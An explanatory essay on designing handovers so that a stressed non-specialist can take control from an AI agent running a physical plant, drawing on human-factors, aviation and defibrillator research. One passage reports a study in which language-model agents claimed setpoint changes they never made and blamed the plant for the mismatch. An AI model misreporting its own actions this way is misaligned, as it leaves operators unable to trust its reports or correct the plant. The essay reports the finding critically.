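# Designing AI agents that run physical systems so that a stressed non-specialist can take over

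## What a handover involves and who may have to take over

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with little or no step-by-step human instruction. Some agents now act on physical systems such as water plants, laboratory equipment, vehicles and robots. When such an agent cannot or should not continue, a person has to take control. The handover is the whole transfer of control from agent to person, including what the person learns during it. The takeover is the person's part of the handover, from noticing the need to take control to having the system under control. Most research on takeovers concerns people who know the machine. The harder case is a non-specialist, someone with no training in operating the system, though perhaps skilled at something else.

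In an invented example, an agent runs a small waterworks at night. It decides which pumps to run, when to wash the filters and how much coagulant to add. Coagulant is a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so that the filters can catch it. The only person on site is a caretaker, who looks after the buildings and has never operated the plant. After hours of heavy rain, the river water turns brown. The agent raises the coagulant dose twice, and the treated water stays within limits until the dosing pump reaches its maximum. An alarm sounds. The control-room screen shows forty readings, a fluently written log of the agent's recent decisions and a button marked "Manual". The caretaker cannot tell whether the water leaving the works is fit to drink, whether the agent is still doing anything, or what the button would do.

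### The layers of a plant and the place of the agent

A handover depends heavily on what still works after the agent stops. A plant's lowest layer consists of the instruments that measure it and the valves, pumps and heaters that act on it. The next layer consists of basic controllers, which are simple, fast devices that each hold one quantity at a target, or setpoint. One might read a chlorine meter and open or close a valve to keep the chlorine level constant. A hazardous plant also has a safety instrumented system, which shuts equipment down when a reading crosses a limit. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, separate from normal control. A chlorine store, for example, might have a leak detector that closes the supply valve whatever the controllers are doing.

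An agent usually sits above the basic controllers and changes their targets. According to *From Detection to Action* (2026), language models in industrial automation mostly supervise existing controllers rather than replace them, although some experiments have let a model set a thermostat or a fan directly. An agent may also switch the plant's mode, which changes how the plant responds to the same input. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), the agent normally responds to a fault by changing the mode and then adjusting the targets within it. A person who takes over between these two steps may therefore find the plant in an unfamiliar mode with targets left over from the previous one.

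Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested the supervisory arrangement in simulation. Every five minutes a language model proposed purity targets for the top and bottom products of a distillation column, and conventional controllers did the rest. When the model steered the column to a new target away from its usual operating point, its accumulated error was about 36 percent of a standard predictive controller's at the upper end of the confidence interval. When it had to hold the column steady against a disturbance, its error was about ten times the standard controller's. The test covered only one simulated column, but a second family of models also failed at disturbances. If the pattern holds in real plants, whoever takes over is likely to inherit a poorly controlled plant, because a person is most likely to be needed during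 a disturbance.

An advantage of this arrangement is that if the agent drops out, the basic controllers keep working to the last targets they received. Those targets may no longer be right, though. At the waterworks, a dose set for clear water is wrong once the water turns brown.

### What agents now do

The largest deployment among the examples here is in water treatment. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by Korea's public water company, describes machine-learning models that recalculate every one to five minutes and control all eight treatment processes at a plant, down to valve openings and dosing rates. These are statistical models trained on plant data, not language models, but they choose and carry out actions. Visitors from the American Water Works Association described the company's Hwaseong plant similarly (AWWA, 2025). The scale is less certain.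 Shin lists 43 plants as established, but *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, gives projected savings from extending the Hwaseong model to 43 plants.

Hwaseong also has 25 employees working in four-person teams, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. The invented waterworks, with its lone caretaker, is therefore an extrapolation from current practice.

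Elsewhere in Korea, AI water treatment projects are at different stages. Daejeon has deployed AI for one process, an automatic coagulant system scheduled for full operation from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. The autonomous treatment control described in Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* is a research institute's demonstration. Busan's AI-run plant is still planned and is due for completion in 2029.

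Language-model agents are now used in working laboratories. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) reports the first deployment of a language-model multi-agent system in a production synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Given one typed request, the system at the Advanced Light Source in California can find the relevant signals among more than 230,000, then write and run the scripts for a multi-stage procedure. It cut preparation time to about a hundredth of what experts need when writing scripts by hand. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) counts it among the agents that moved from proof of concept to deployment in 2025 and 2026.

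There is less evidence from language models running industrial equipment. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant of the kind that supplies industrial dry rooms. Research groups used the plant daily, but the 14 runs were tests.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes drones, crawling robots and underwater vehicles that inspect power lines, pipelines and offshore wind farms. Inspection is less risky than running a process, because a robot that stops midway usually leaves the pipeline unchanged. The same can't be assumed of robots that handle objects near people, and success in the laboratory is weak evidence of how they will perform elsewhere. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that laboratory trials commonly restrict the objects, the workspace, the length of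 the task and the contact with people.

### How a handover begins

In the simplest case, the agent detects that it has reached the limit of what it can do and issues a takeover request, a signal that a person should take control. Designers can prepare for this case most fully, since the agent can choose what to show and may be able to give some warning. But a takeover request depends on the agent recognising that it is in trouble.

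A person may also decide to intervene without being asked, because the water looks wrong or the robot is moving towards someone. The agent may still be working normally by its own criteria and may keep issuing commands while the person tries to take control. The person also needs to know they are allowed to interrupt. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists authority, information and time among the things operators may lack when they need to step in. A caretaker who fears cutting off a town's water may well wait for someone senior.

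The worst way for a handover to begin is with a silent failure, in which the agent stops doing its job and nothing alerts anyone. In 12 of Joo and Kim's 14 live runs, the agents brought the temperature or humidity into its target band. In at least four runs, however, they reported setpoint changes they had never made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while it reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant.

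No harm followed. A separate safety layer checked every command and refused 25 of the 61 that reached it, and the test software restored the original setpoint after each run. For the open-weight model that made most of the runs, between 24 and 68 percent of the factual claims in a run lacked support in the evidence available at that point. For a closed frontier model that read the plant at every turn, 4 to 19 percent did. Using better models and requiring them to read the instruments should therefore help. Still, a newcomer cannot know how reliable the agent's claims have been, and would do well to check the state of the plant on the instruments and in the controller records before believing the agent's account.

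### Who takes over

Most rules are written for a trained operator. According to Sharma and Pursiainen's summary, the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, and its oversight measures include, where relevant, people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A trained operator knows the plant and has practised on it, and may lack only current information about what it is doing.

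An occupant, such as the caretaker or a passenger in a driverless car, is present for some reason other than operating the system. Occupants can see, hear and smell things that no sensor records, and they can reach the switches. But they may be in danger, and they never agreed to supervise the system.

Bystanders and emergency responders are outsiders to the system and often encounter it after something has gone wrong. A firefighter is trained, equipped and used to pressure, but may be seeing the machine for the first time while dealing with a fire. This kind of situation arose in the robotaxi incidents of 2025 and 2026.

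The remote helper has nearly the opposite strengths. This person may know the system thoroughly and have the manufacturer's tools, but sees only what the cameras and instruments transmit and can do nothing if the link fails. For the waterworks, it is probably sensible to pair a remote operator who understands the dosing with a caretaker who can look into the tank. The handover then has to work for two people with different views of the plant and make clear which of them is in control.

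### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of why takeovers go badly, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automation in process plants and cockpits can enlarge the problems with human operators that it was meant to remove. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including handling abnormal conditions.

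The same step takes away the practice that those tasks require. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, whereas a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. An operator who has not been controlling the plant also lacks an up-to-date picture of its state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plant might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act at once has very little information to act on. Since something is usually wrong with the process by then, she argued, the person taking over needs to be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload.

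Watching the automation is also hard, because even a motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when little happens. Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, as the agent at the waterworks did by raising the dose. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

Her paper is a short argument built on other people's studies, and it concerns trained operators, so not all of it applies to the caretaker. Skill can't fade in someone who never had it, but three other problems apply in full. The caretaker lacks a picture of what the plant is doing, the automation can hide a failure, and the caretaker has to take over at the hardest moments. Her main remedy, regular practice on the plant or a simulator, is hardly available to someone nobody expected to take over. Her advice that the plant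 should shut down automatically where this is simple and cheap carries over better. The design problem is much harder where shutting down is neither simple nor cheap, or is itself dangerous.

She held that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Joo and Kim's results show that a language-model agent can give a plausible explanation without taking any action, so a person can't rely on the explanation alone, even though plain sentences seem to make the agent easier to check.

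According to Blue Dot Network's case study, the Hwaseong system removed reliance on manual intervention during crises, such as sudden muddy water after heavy rain. That may be true of the crises in the system's training data, and real-time dosing is probably faster than a manual response, which Shin says takes half an hour or more. Bainbridge's argument concerns the other crises, which will be rarer and stranger. She also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. In Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026), the mayor gives the retirement of experienced staff as one reason to adopt AI. This is reasonable as staffing policy, but it also means that fewer people will know how to run the plant without the system.

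The usual remedies are also open to question. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's idea to her own discipline and its reliance on training, procedures, design and more automation. For example, a takeover screen that gives someone forty more readings during a crisis would be a solution that makes the problem worse.

### A way back from the agent

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner bodies from seven countries, including the US, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It is non-binding guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure on using AI in the computers that control physical processes. The agencies advise them to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes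 part in the decision, for reasons of safety and delay. They warn elsewhere that problems with active AI control can escalate before operators notice.

CISA and its partners want a failsafe that returns any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual operation. They say owners should set performance thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI, and should include ways to bypass or replace it in their emergency procedures. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

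In this publication, the agencies placed language models mainly in a plant's business offices and simpler predictive models nearer the machinery. Within the year, Joo and Kim's agents were writing setpoints to a live plant. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK* that infrastructure organisations in general are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than the methods for assuring it mature. They list unsafe handoffs among the ways people lose effective control.

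Of the two fallbacks in the CISA guidance, conventional automation is much easier for a non-specialist than manual operation. Manual operation requires someone who can run the plant, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills. With conventional automation, the controllers keep regulating, and the caretaker only has to remove the agent and confirm that the targets are suitable. But someone must have chosen those targets beforehand. Joo and Kim's software returned to a known baseline, whereas Rosenthal's safety check, when it blocked a proposal, kept the last target that had passed. After the river water has been changing for hours, either target could be wrong.

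### Three questions for the person who has just arrived

Handover legibility is how well a person who has just arrived can tell from the agent's display what is happening, what comes next and how to make the system safe. It depends on the reader as well as the display, so a screen that serves a control-room operator may be illegible to a caretaker.

To understand what is happening, the caretaker needs to know that the river is muddy, that the dosing pump is at its limit, and whether the agent has given up control. A list of forty accurate readings would not make this clear.

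In a handover, the agent tells the caretaker what will happen next in the plant and what the agent itself will do. For example, dirty water will reach the storage tank in perhaps twenty minutes, and the agent will close the outlet before then, or will do nothing. Without this information, the caretaker cannot judge how long there is to think, or whether touching a control will interfere with something already under way.

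To answer *How do I make it safe?*, the caretaker needs to know what action they can take, what it will do, and how long it will keep the system safe. For example, "Close the outlet valve; the town has six hours of water in the tank" would be enough if it were true.

A trained operator asks these questions roughly in that order, because the diagnosis guides the remedy. A non-specialist may need the answer to the last question first. The caretaker can close a valve without understanding coagulation, and can then call someone who does understand it.

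## What an untrained person can do under stress

An alarm at night can both startle and surprise the caretaker. Startle is the body's response to something sudden and intense, such as a siren. Surprise is the response to something that does not fit what the person expected, such as brown water in a tank that the screen shows as normal. Either can happen without the other, and they interfere with a takeover in different ways.

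### Startle and surprise

A startled person reflexively blinks, raises the shoulders and bends the elbows within about a tenth of a second, according to *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026). If the threat continues, breathing and heart rate rise and the body releases cortisol, a stress hormone. Attention goes to the threat at the expense of deliberate thought, so the person may notice less of their surroundings and have less capacity to decide what to do.

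A surprised person has trouble understanding what is happening. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) explain this in terms of a frame, the linked knowledge and procedures through which a person interprets events. When the facts stop fitting the frame, the person has to find another one, which takes effort and is harder under stress. Some people stay confused, and others settle on a new frame that is also wrong. Surprise lasts longer than startle, according to Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. A mismatch that the person cannot resolve can itself cause stress.

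Landman and colleagues tested how surprise affected 20 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 7,000 flying hours. In a moving simulator, each pilot recovered twice from the same stall, in which the wings lose lift and the pilot has to lower the nose. They had all just reviewed and practised the recovery procedure. In one trial, they knew a stall was coming. In the other, the researchers had told them that a different part of the experiment had begun, and asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale placed low in the cockpit just as the stall started.

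When they expected the stall, 16 of the 20 pilots began by lowering the nose, as the procedure requires, but only 6 did when it surprised them. The number who met each of the other three criteria fell from 11 to 6, from 10 to 5 and from 9 to 3, and no pilot met more criteria when surprised than when prepared. The average time to the first control input rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although part of that delay probably came from looking away from the instruments. Fear is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because the pilots reported only slightly more anxiety in the surprise trial and the difference was not statistically significant. All of them still recovered the aircraft safely.

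These pilots had trouble applying a procedure they had practised the same day. The caretaker has no procedure to apply and no better frame to switch to, so the display has to supply both. The experiment had no untrained group, so it is hard to say how much worse an untrained person would do.

Chen and colleagues got a different result. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight simulated flights while listening to spoken numbers and clicking a button once for odd and twice for even. Responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no separate effect once the analysis accounted for startle and for differences between the flights. However, Landman and colleagues measured whether pilots followed the right procedure, while Chen and colleagues measured how much attention pilots had to spare. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their simulated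 events may have been too simple to require much rethinking.

The pilots' performance depended more on what they had to do than on how startled they were. In the engine failure, which required them to steer against the pull of the remaining engine, accuracy on the number task fell about 26 percentage points below each pilot's baseline, and the disturbance lasted for all 28 seconds of measurement. A lightning flash with loud thunder startled the pilots, but its effect passed quickly. A false stall warning required no action but kept disturbing them, possibly because it kept sounding. For the waterworks, this suggests that an alarm should go quiet once someone has responded to it.

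### What stress does to thinking

Broader evidence comes from laboratory experiments that put people under brief stress and then test their thinking. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined such experiments in a meta-analysis. Stress impaired working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and update it) and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch to a new rule or way of thinking). It had mixed effects on inhibition (the ability to suppress a habitual response or ignore a distraction).

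Weaker working memory makes it harder for the caretaker to compare a reading on one screen with a limit on another. Some of the evidence Shields and colleagues review suggests the impairment is clearest when there is a lot to remember. They also report that stress generally impairs recall from long-term memory. Someone who saw the outlet valve once, on a tour of the building two years ago, may not remember where it is.

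In one standard test of flexibility, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, and the typical error is to keep using the old rule. The equivalent at the waterworks would probably be pressing "Manual" repeatedly after it has failed. This is an inference from card sorting to plant controls, but a designer can guard against the error with little effort.

The results on inhibition are more encouraging. Stress made people worse at ignoring irrelevant information but better at holding back an action. Shields and colleagues describe the overall state as "more reactive processing of salient stimuli but greater control over actions". If so, a stressed person may be quite able to follow an instruction to leave something alone. Dang (2017) disputed the finding in a commentary also titled *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, arguing that the meta-analysis had miscategorized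 many of the inhibition tasks. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative had little support in the existing literature.

The result on flexibility is not settled either. Shields and colleagues had few studies of it, and the later experiment *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* found a brief improvement. In an earlier meta-analysis of people given cortisol, working memory was worse during the first hour, when a takeover usually happens, and better slightly later. Many of the effects also differed between men and women, so the averages are a poor guide to how a particular caretaker will cope.

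Stress can also change how people choose. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarises a second meta-analysis, on decisions under uncertainty, in which stress had significant effects only where seeking rewards and taking risks was a disadvantage. One proposed explanation is that stressed people decide without considering all the options. If so, a menu of eight responses would suit the caretaker poorly, even if each were clearly worded.

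### What a defibrillator leaves to its user

Some machines are built for a frightened person with no training. The most familiar is the automated external defibrillator, a portable device that gives an electric shock to someone whose heart rhythm has become chaotic. Switching it on starts a recorded voice, which tells the user to bare the patient's chest, peel the backing off two adhesive pads and stick them where the drawings show. It then tells everyone to keep clear while the device reads the heart rhythm. If a shock would help, it tells the user to make sure nobody is touching the patient and press the shock button. If not, it tells the user to continue chest compressions.

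The user never has to interpret a heart rhythm. The defibrillator determines whether a shock is needed and charges itself to the correct dose, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Study* (2003). The user still has to recognise that someone has collapsed and may need the device, but after that, voice prompts give each step.

This works only if the device makes the decision well. In a test on children's heart rhythms summarised in BestBETs' *The Use of Automatic External Defibrillators in Children*, the device recommended a shock for 96 percent of recordings of the most common shockable rhythm and 71 percent of recordings of another. It missed the rest, but it never recommended a shock for a rhythm that did not call for one, so a user who obeyed the voice would not have shocked a child who didn't need it.

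The best-known test of automated external defibrillators (AEDs) on untrained people is by Gundry and colleagues (1999), who compared schoolchildren with emergency professionals in a mock cardiac arrest. CBS News reported that 15 sixth-graders were briefly taught how to remove the pads from their backing and where to place them. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock. Paramedics took 67 seconds, according to Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly*, which put the children's instruction at one minute. The 23-second gap is small given the difference in training. But only 15 children took part, nobody's life was at stake, and the instruction covered the pads, which cause many of the errors in later studies.

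In a larger study, *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, 226 of 236 people, or 96 percent, delivered a shock with a defibrillator without any instruction. Fifteen minutes of theory then made them faster. This is the best evidence here that a machine can guide someone with no training through a technical task, although the 96 percent figure doesn't measure how well they delivered the shock.

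*Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators* reports a simulation in which 85 of 90 laypeople failed to clear other people away before the shock, 25 left the cover on a pad, 22 put a pad in the wrong place and 11 left the cable unconnected. In *Effect of patient clothing removal with scissors on time to defibrillation*, a randomised trial with 40 lay rescuers, only 4 placed the front pad correctly. Trained people do little better by strict standards. *Impact of secondary anterior-posterior defibrillator pad placement on chest compression interruptions* found that Dutch ambulance teams placed only 11 percent of lower left chest pads, and no breastbone pads, in exactly the right position.

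A defibrillator usually can't sense whether the user has misplaced a pad or failed to clear bystanders, so its voice prompts move on to the next step as though the user had made no mistake. It can detect a missing cable, which breaks the electrical circuit, and repeat the instruction. The drawings of where the pads go are clear enough, but nothing tells users whether their placement matches.

### What one button starts in an aircraft

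Garmin's Autoland applies the same approach to a light aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. More than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). A passenger starts it by lifting a guard and pressing one button. On the recently approved Epic E1000 AX, passengers can reach activation controls from several places in the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*). The system also starts by itself if the pilot does not respond to a check after it detects erratic flying or after an emergency descent.

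When the passenger presses the button, the autopilot levels the wings or climbs away from high ground while the system chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the US aviation regulator, the system transmits an emergency code and a Mayday call, then waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft. It flies to the airport, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. The passenger does not have to choose a runway or know what flaps are.

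Autoland keeps passengers informed throughout. The first spoken message, as FLYING Magazine quotes it, begins "The emergency Autoland system is controlling the aircraft", then says that it will land at the safest nearby airport and asks them to stay calm. According to Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence*, a simple map and plain labels such as "speed" and "altitude" replace the pilot's instruments. A message tells passengers to keep their hands and feet away from the controls, which also reassures them that they do not have to help fly. Later messages tell them to fasten their seat belts and, once the engines have stopped, explain how to open the door.

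A pilot can switch Autoland off with one button. The display then confirms that it is off and shows how to switch it back on, in case someone pressed the button by accident (Garmin, 2023).

### The first emergency use

Autoland landed an aircraft in a real emergency for the first time on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically, flew to an airport near Denver and landed safely. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the message the system broadcast on the way, which included the words "pilot incapacitation".

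Both pilots were conscious. The company that operated the aircraft said the pilots chose to leave Autoland on because of icing, cloud, mountains and an unexplained loss of pressure. It also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", meaning that the pilots could either let Autoland do everything or switch it off and do everything themselves. Another pilot heard one of them on the emergency frequency, speaking through what sounded like an oxygen mask, but the tower controller treated the aircraft as if it had no radio. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the crew could not change frequency without cancelling Autoland.

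The false message spread beyond the control tower and into the news. OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), an entry in an official monitor of AI incidents, lists an ABC News headline that described the pilot as incapacitated. Autoland checks whether a pilot responds, not whether the pilot is conscious, so "no response from the pilot" would have been accurate and just as useful to a controller. The operator's statement does not explain why the check failed to register two conscious pilots. An agent's handover message could be wrong in the same way if it announced "operator absent" when the agent had detected only that nobody had touched the keyboard.

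The Air Current traces the problem to the assumption that the crew could not fly. Garmin and the regulators had approved the system on that basis, which allowed lower standards of reliability than for the automatic landing systems in airliners. Garmin designed the screens for passengers, partly to keep frightened people away from the controls, and gave less thought to what a conscious pilot would want. Anna Dietrich, a consultant quoted in the article, defends the general approach, arguing that automating a whole function is usually safer than sharing it because it leaves fewer chances for errors between person and machine. That seems right for a lone passenger. At a waterworks, though, the person who arrives could be a caretaker or an off-duty engineer, and the engineer will need to take over one pump without cancelling everything else.

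The automation landed successfully, but the landing provides almost no evidence about whether untrained people can use it, because no passenger was on board and nobody pressed the button. In October 2026, Daleo still counted only one recorded real-world activation. The case for the passenger screens is based on their design and on demonstrations. The evidence for defibrillators is much stronger because they have been tested with hundreds of laypeople.

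### Design rules for the person at the waterworks

Stress weakens memory, and even practised pilots lose track of a procedure when something surprises them. The screen should therefore let people recognise the action instead of having to recall it, for example by showing a photograph of the outlet valve, its location and an arrow for the direction to turn it. The same picture should be on the valve. The misplaced pads suggest that a picture alone may not be enough where position matters. In that case it is better to change the object, for instance by fitting a valve handle that turns only one way.

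Instructions should appear one at a time, each after the previous step is complete, so that someone with little working memory to spare doesn't have to remember step four while doing step two. Trained operators will find this slow, so they should be able to skip to the full display. The instructions should also be few. In the video-call study, laypeople with a remote guide switched the device on sooner than those without one, but took at least twice as long to attach the pads and longer overall.

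*Visible confirmation.* After each action, the screen should show whether it worked, based on a measurement of the result. A message such as "Outlet closed, flow zero" is useful if the reading comes from a flow meter, but if the agent generates it, it may be as false as the reports from Joo and Kim's agents. When an action fails, the screen should say so and offer a different one, because a stressed person may otherwise repeat the first. Where no sensor can confirm a step, the screen could prompt the caretaker to look and answer a simple question, such as whether water is still running into the channel.

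*The person should not have to diagnose the fault.* The defibrillator interprets the rhythm, and Autoland chooses the airport. Likewise, the caretaker should not have to work out why the water is brown before making it safe. This is the most valuable of the four rules and the hardest to apply to an AI agent. The defibrillator and Autoland are working machines that make decisions when a person is incapacitated, but in a handover from an agent, the decision-maker that has failed may be the agent itself. The instructions and the safe stop should therefore come from something simple that does not depend on the agent, such as the basic controllers or the safety instrumented system.

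These rules are inferences from pilots, laboratory volunteers and lay rescuers. None of the experiments tested them together on an industrial plant.

### Where a plant is harder

Both devices do one narrow job. A defibrillator checks whether a shock is needed, and Autoland lands the aircraft on a runway. Their makers could work out the whole sequence in advance because each one handles nearly the same emergency every time.

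However, the FAA warns in its notice that Autoland does not check whether a runway is closed, avoid other aircraft, or detect people and equipment on the runway. If it loses its satellite signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. According to The Air Current, it also cannot break off a landing and try again. These limits are acceptable in a system for people who would otherwise probably die, but they would be harder to accept in a plant where calling an engineer and waiting ten minutes might be safer than pressing the button.

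The right response to one failure at a waterworks can be wrong for another. Closing the outlet keeps dirty water out of the town's supply, but if the treated water is fine and the agent has only lost its connection, closing the outlet starts to run down the town's reserve for no reason. A single button suits a plant only if one safe state is acceptable for nearly every failure, and some plants have no such state.

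Choosing between two or three possible responses requires a little of the diagnosis that the design was meant to remove, but the choice can still depend on something the caretaker can see. A frightened person with a torch can answer "Is the water in this tank clear or brown?" but not "Has coagulation failed?"

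## How long a takeover takes

Even with good instructions, the caretaker needs time to notice the alarm, read the screen and act. Nearly all measurements of takeover time come from cars. Many cars on sale can steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road, which engineers call Level 2 automation. In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away to read or watch a film, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. Takeover time is the time from that request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first control action.

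### The standard experiment

Researchers usually measure takeover time in a driving simulator. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a typical experiment, in which 57 people each took over nine times. The researchers first explained what the automation could and could not do and gave everyone ten minutes of practice. The simulated car then drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while the participant did a memory task, pressing a button when a blue box returned to an earlier position. Tasks like this stand in for whatever drivers might do while the car drives itself.

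Between 30 and 60 seconds into the drive, three beeps sounded and the words "Please Take Over!" appeared on the windscreen because a crash blocked the lane seven seconds ahead. This gave a time budget of seven seconds, which is the time between the request and the point when the automation can no longer cope. The participant had to pull out, pass the crash and return to the lane.

Researchers judge the speed and quality of a takeover separately. Many measure speed as the time until the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake more than 10 percent, so resting a hand on the wheel does not count. For quality, Liang and colleagues recorded the hardest braking, largest steering angle and shortest time to collision, meaning the time left before impact if nothing changed speed. Participants also rated their satisfaction and worry, and said how much more or less time they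 would have liked. All six measures got worse in heavier traffic, although drivers always had seven seconds to take over.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Only five of the studies used a real car.

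The researchers analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of one change because all else stays the same. They also looked for correlations across all the experiments, which uses far more data but makes it easier to mistake one cause for another. Finally, they built a statistical model that combined both methods and allowed for some experiments producing slower times overall.

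The paired comparisons gave these average differences:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |
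| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

The model gave the same results for urgency, handheld devices, visual tasks and alerts. In its baseline case, a driver doing a hands-free visual task hears an urgent request and takes over in 2.15 seconds on average. Holding a device raises the average to 2.71 seconds, and a situation with little urgency raises it to 3.43. These effects multiply, so a driver holding a device in a situation with little urgency would take about 4.3 seconds on average. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and choose to respond promptly.

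Practice is the effect that matters most for the caretaker. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the pooled times come from people who had just taken over in the same simulator. A caretaker's first takeover may be their only one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparing and training drivers would help more than inventing new kinds of alert. The caretaker will have had no such training, but the choice of alert still matters, because a silent message on a control-room screen would be a poor way to summon someone from another building.

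### What newer reviews add

Later reviews have added detail to these results but haven't produced a better average. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that drivers took over more slowly when a task occupied their eyes and mind, and more slowly still when it also occupied their hands. This fits the earlier result on handheld devices.

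Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies in 2025. According to a summary by NRSO, a Greek road safety observatory, shorter takeover times were associated with harder acceleration, more wandering in the lane and a moderate increase in crash rates. This is only a correlation, since the same emergency can make a driver both quick and rough, but designers still cannot assume that a fast takeover is a good one. Traffic was associated with shorter takeover times in Sekadakis and Yannis's analysis but longer ones in Zhang and colleagues' review.

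*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and argues against a single fixed time budget. It proposes that the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation, then add a buffer of spare time for carrying out the manoeuvre. From ten studies that recommended a time budget, the paper calculates an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of a further 6.0 seconds. Its own simulator experiment also supported buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds.

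The six-second average is less reliable than it looks, because it partly reflects which time budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. The general point, that people usually take their first control action early in the takeover and need most of the total time after it, is more reliable.

### First touch, stable control and understanding

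Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed the parts of a takeover separately. They put 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 in a simulator, divided into four groups. One group drove manually, one watched the automation, and the other two used a tablet, one to read newspaper articles and one to play Tetris. Each driver faced five situations that required a takeover, such as a hazard the automation could not handle, while cameras and an eye tracker recorded what they did.

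Among the Tetris players, 90 percent had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds of the request. It took 6 to 7 seconds for 90 percent to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, 7 to 8 seconds for 90 percent to have switched off the automation, and 12 to 15 seconds for 90 percent to have glanced at a mirror and at the speedometer. Many of them were therefore probably in control for several seconds before checking what was behind them or how fast they were going.

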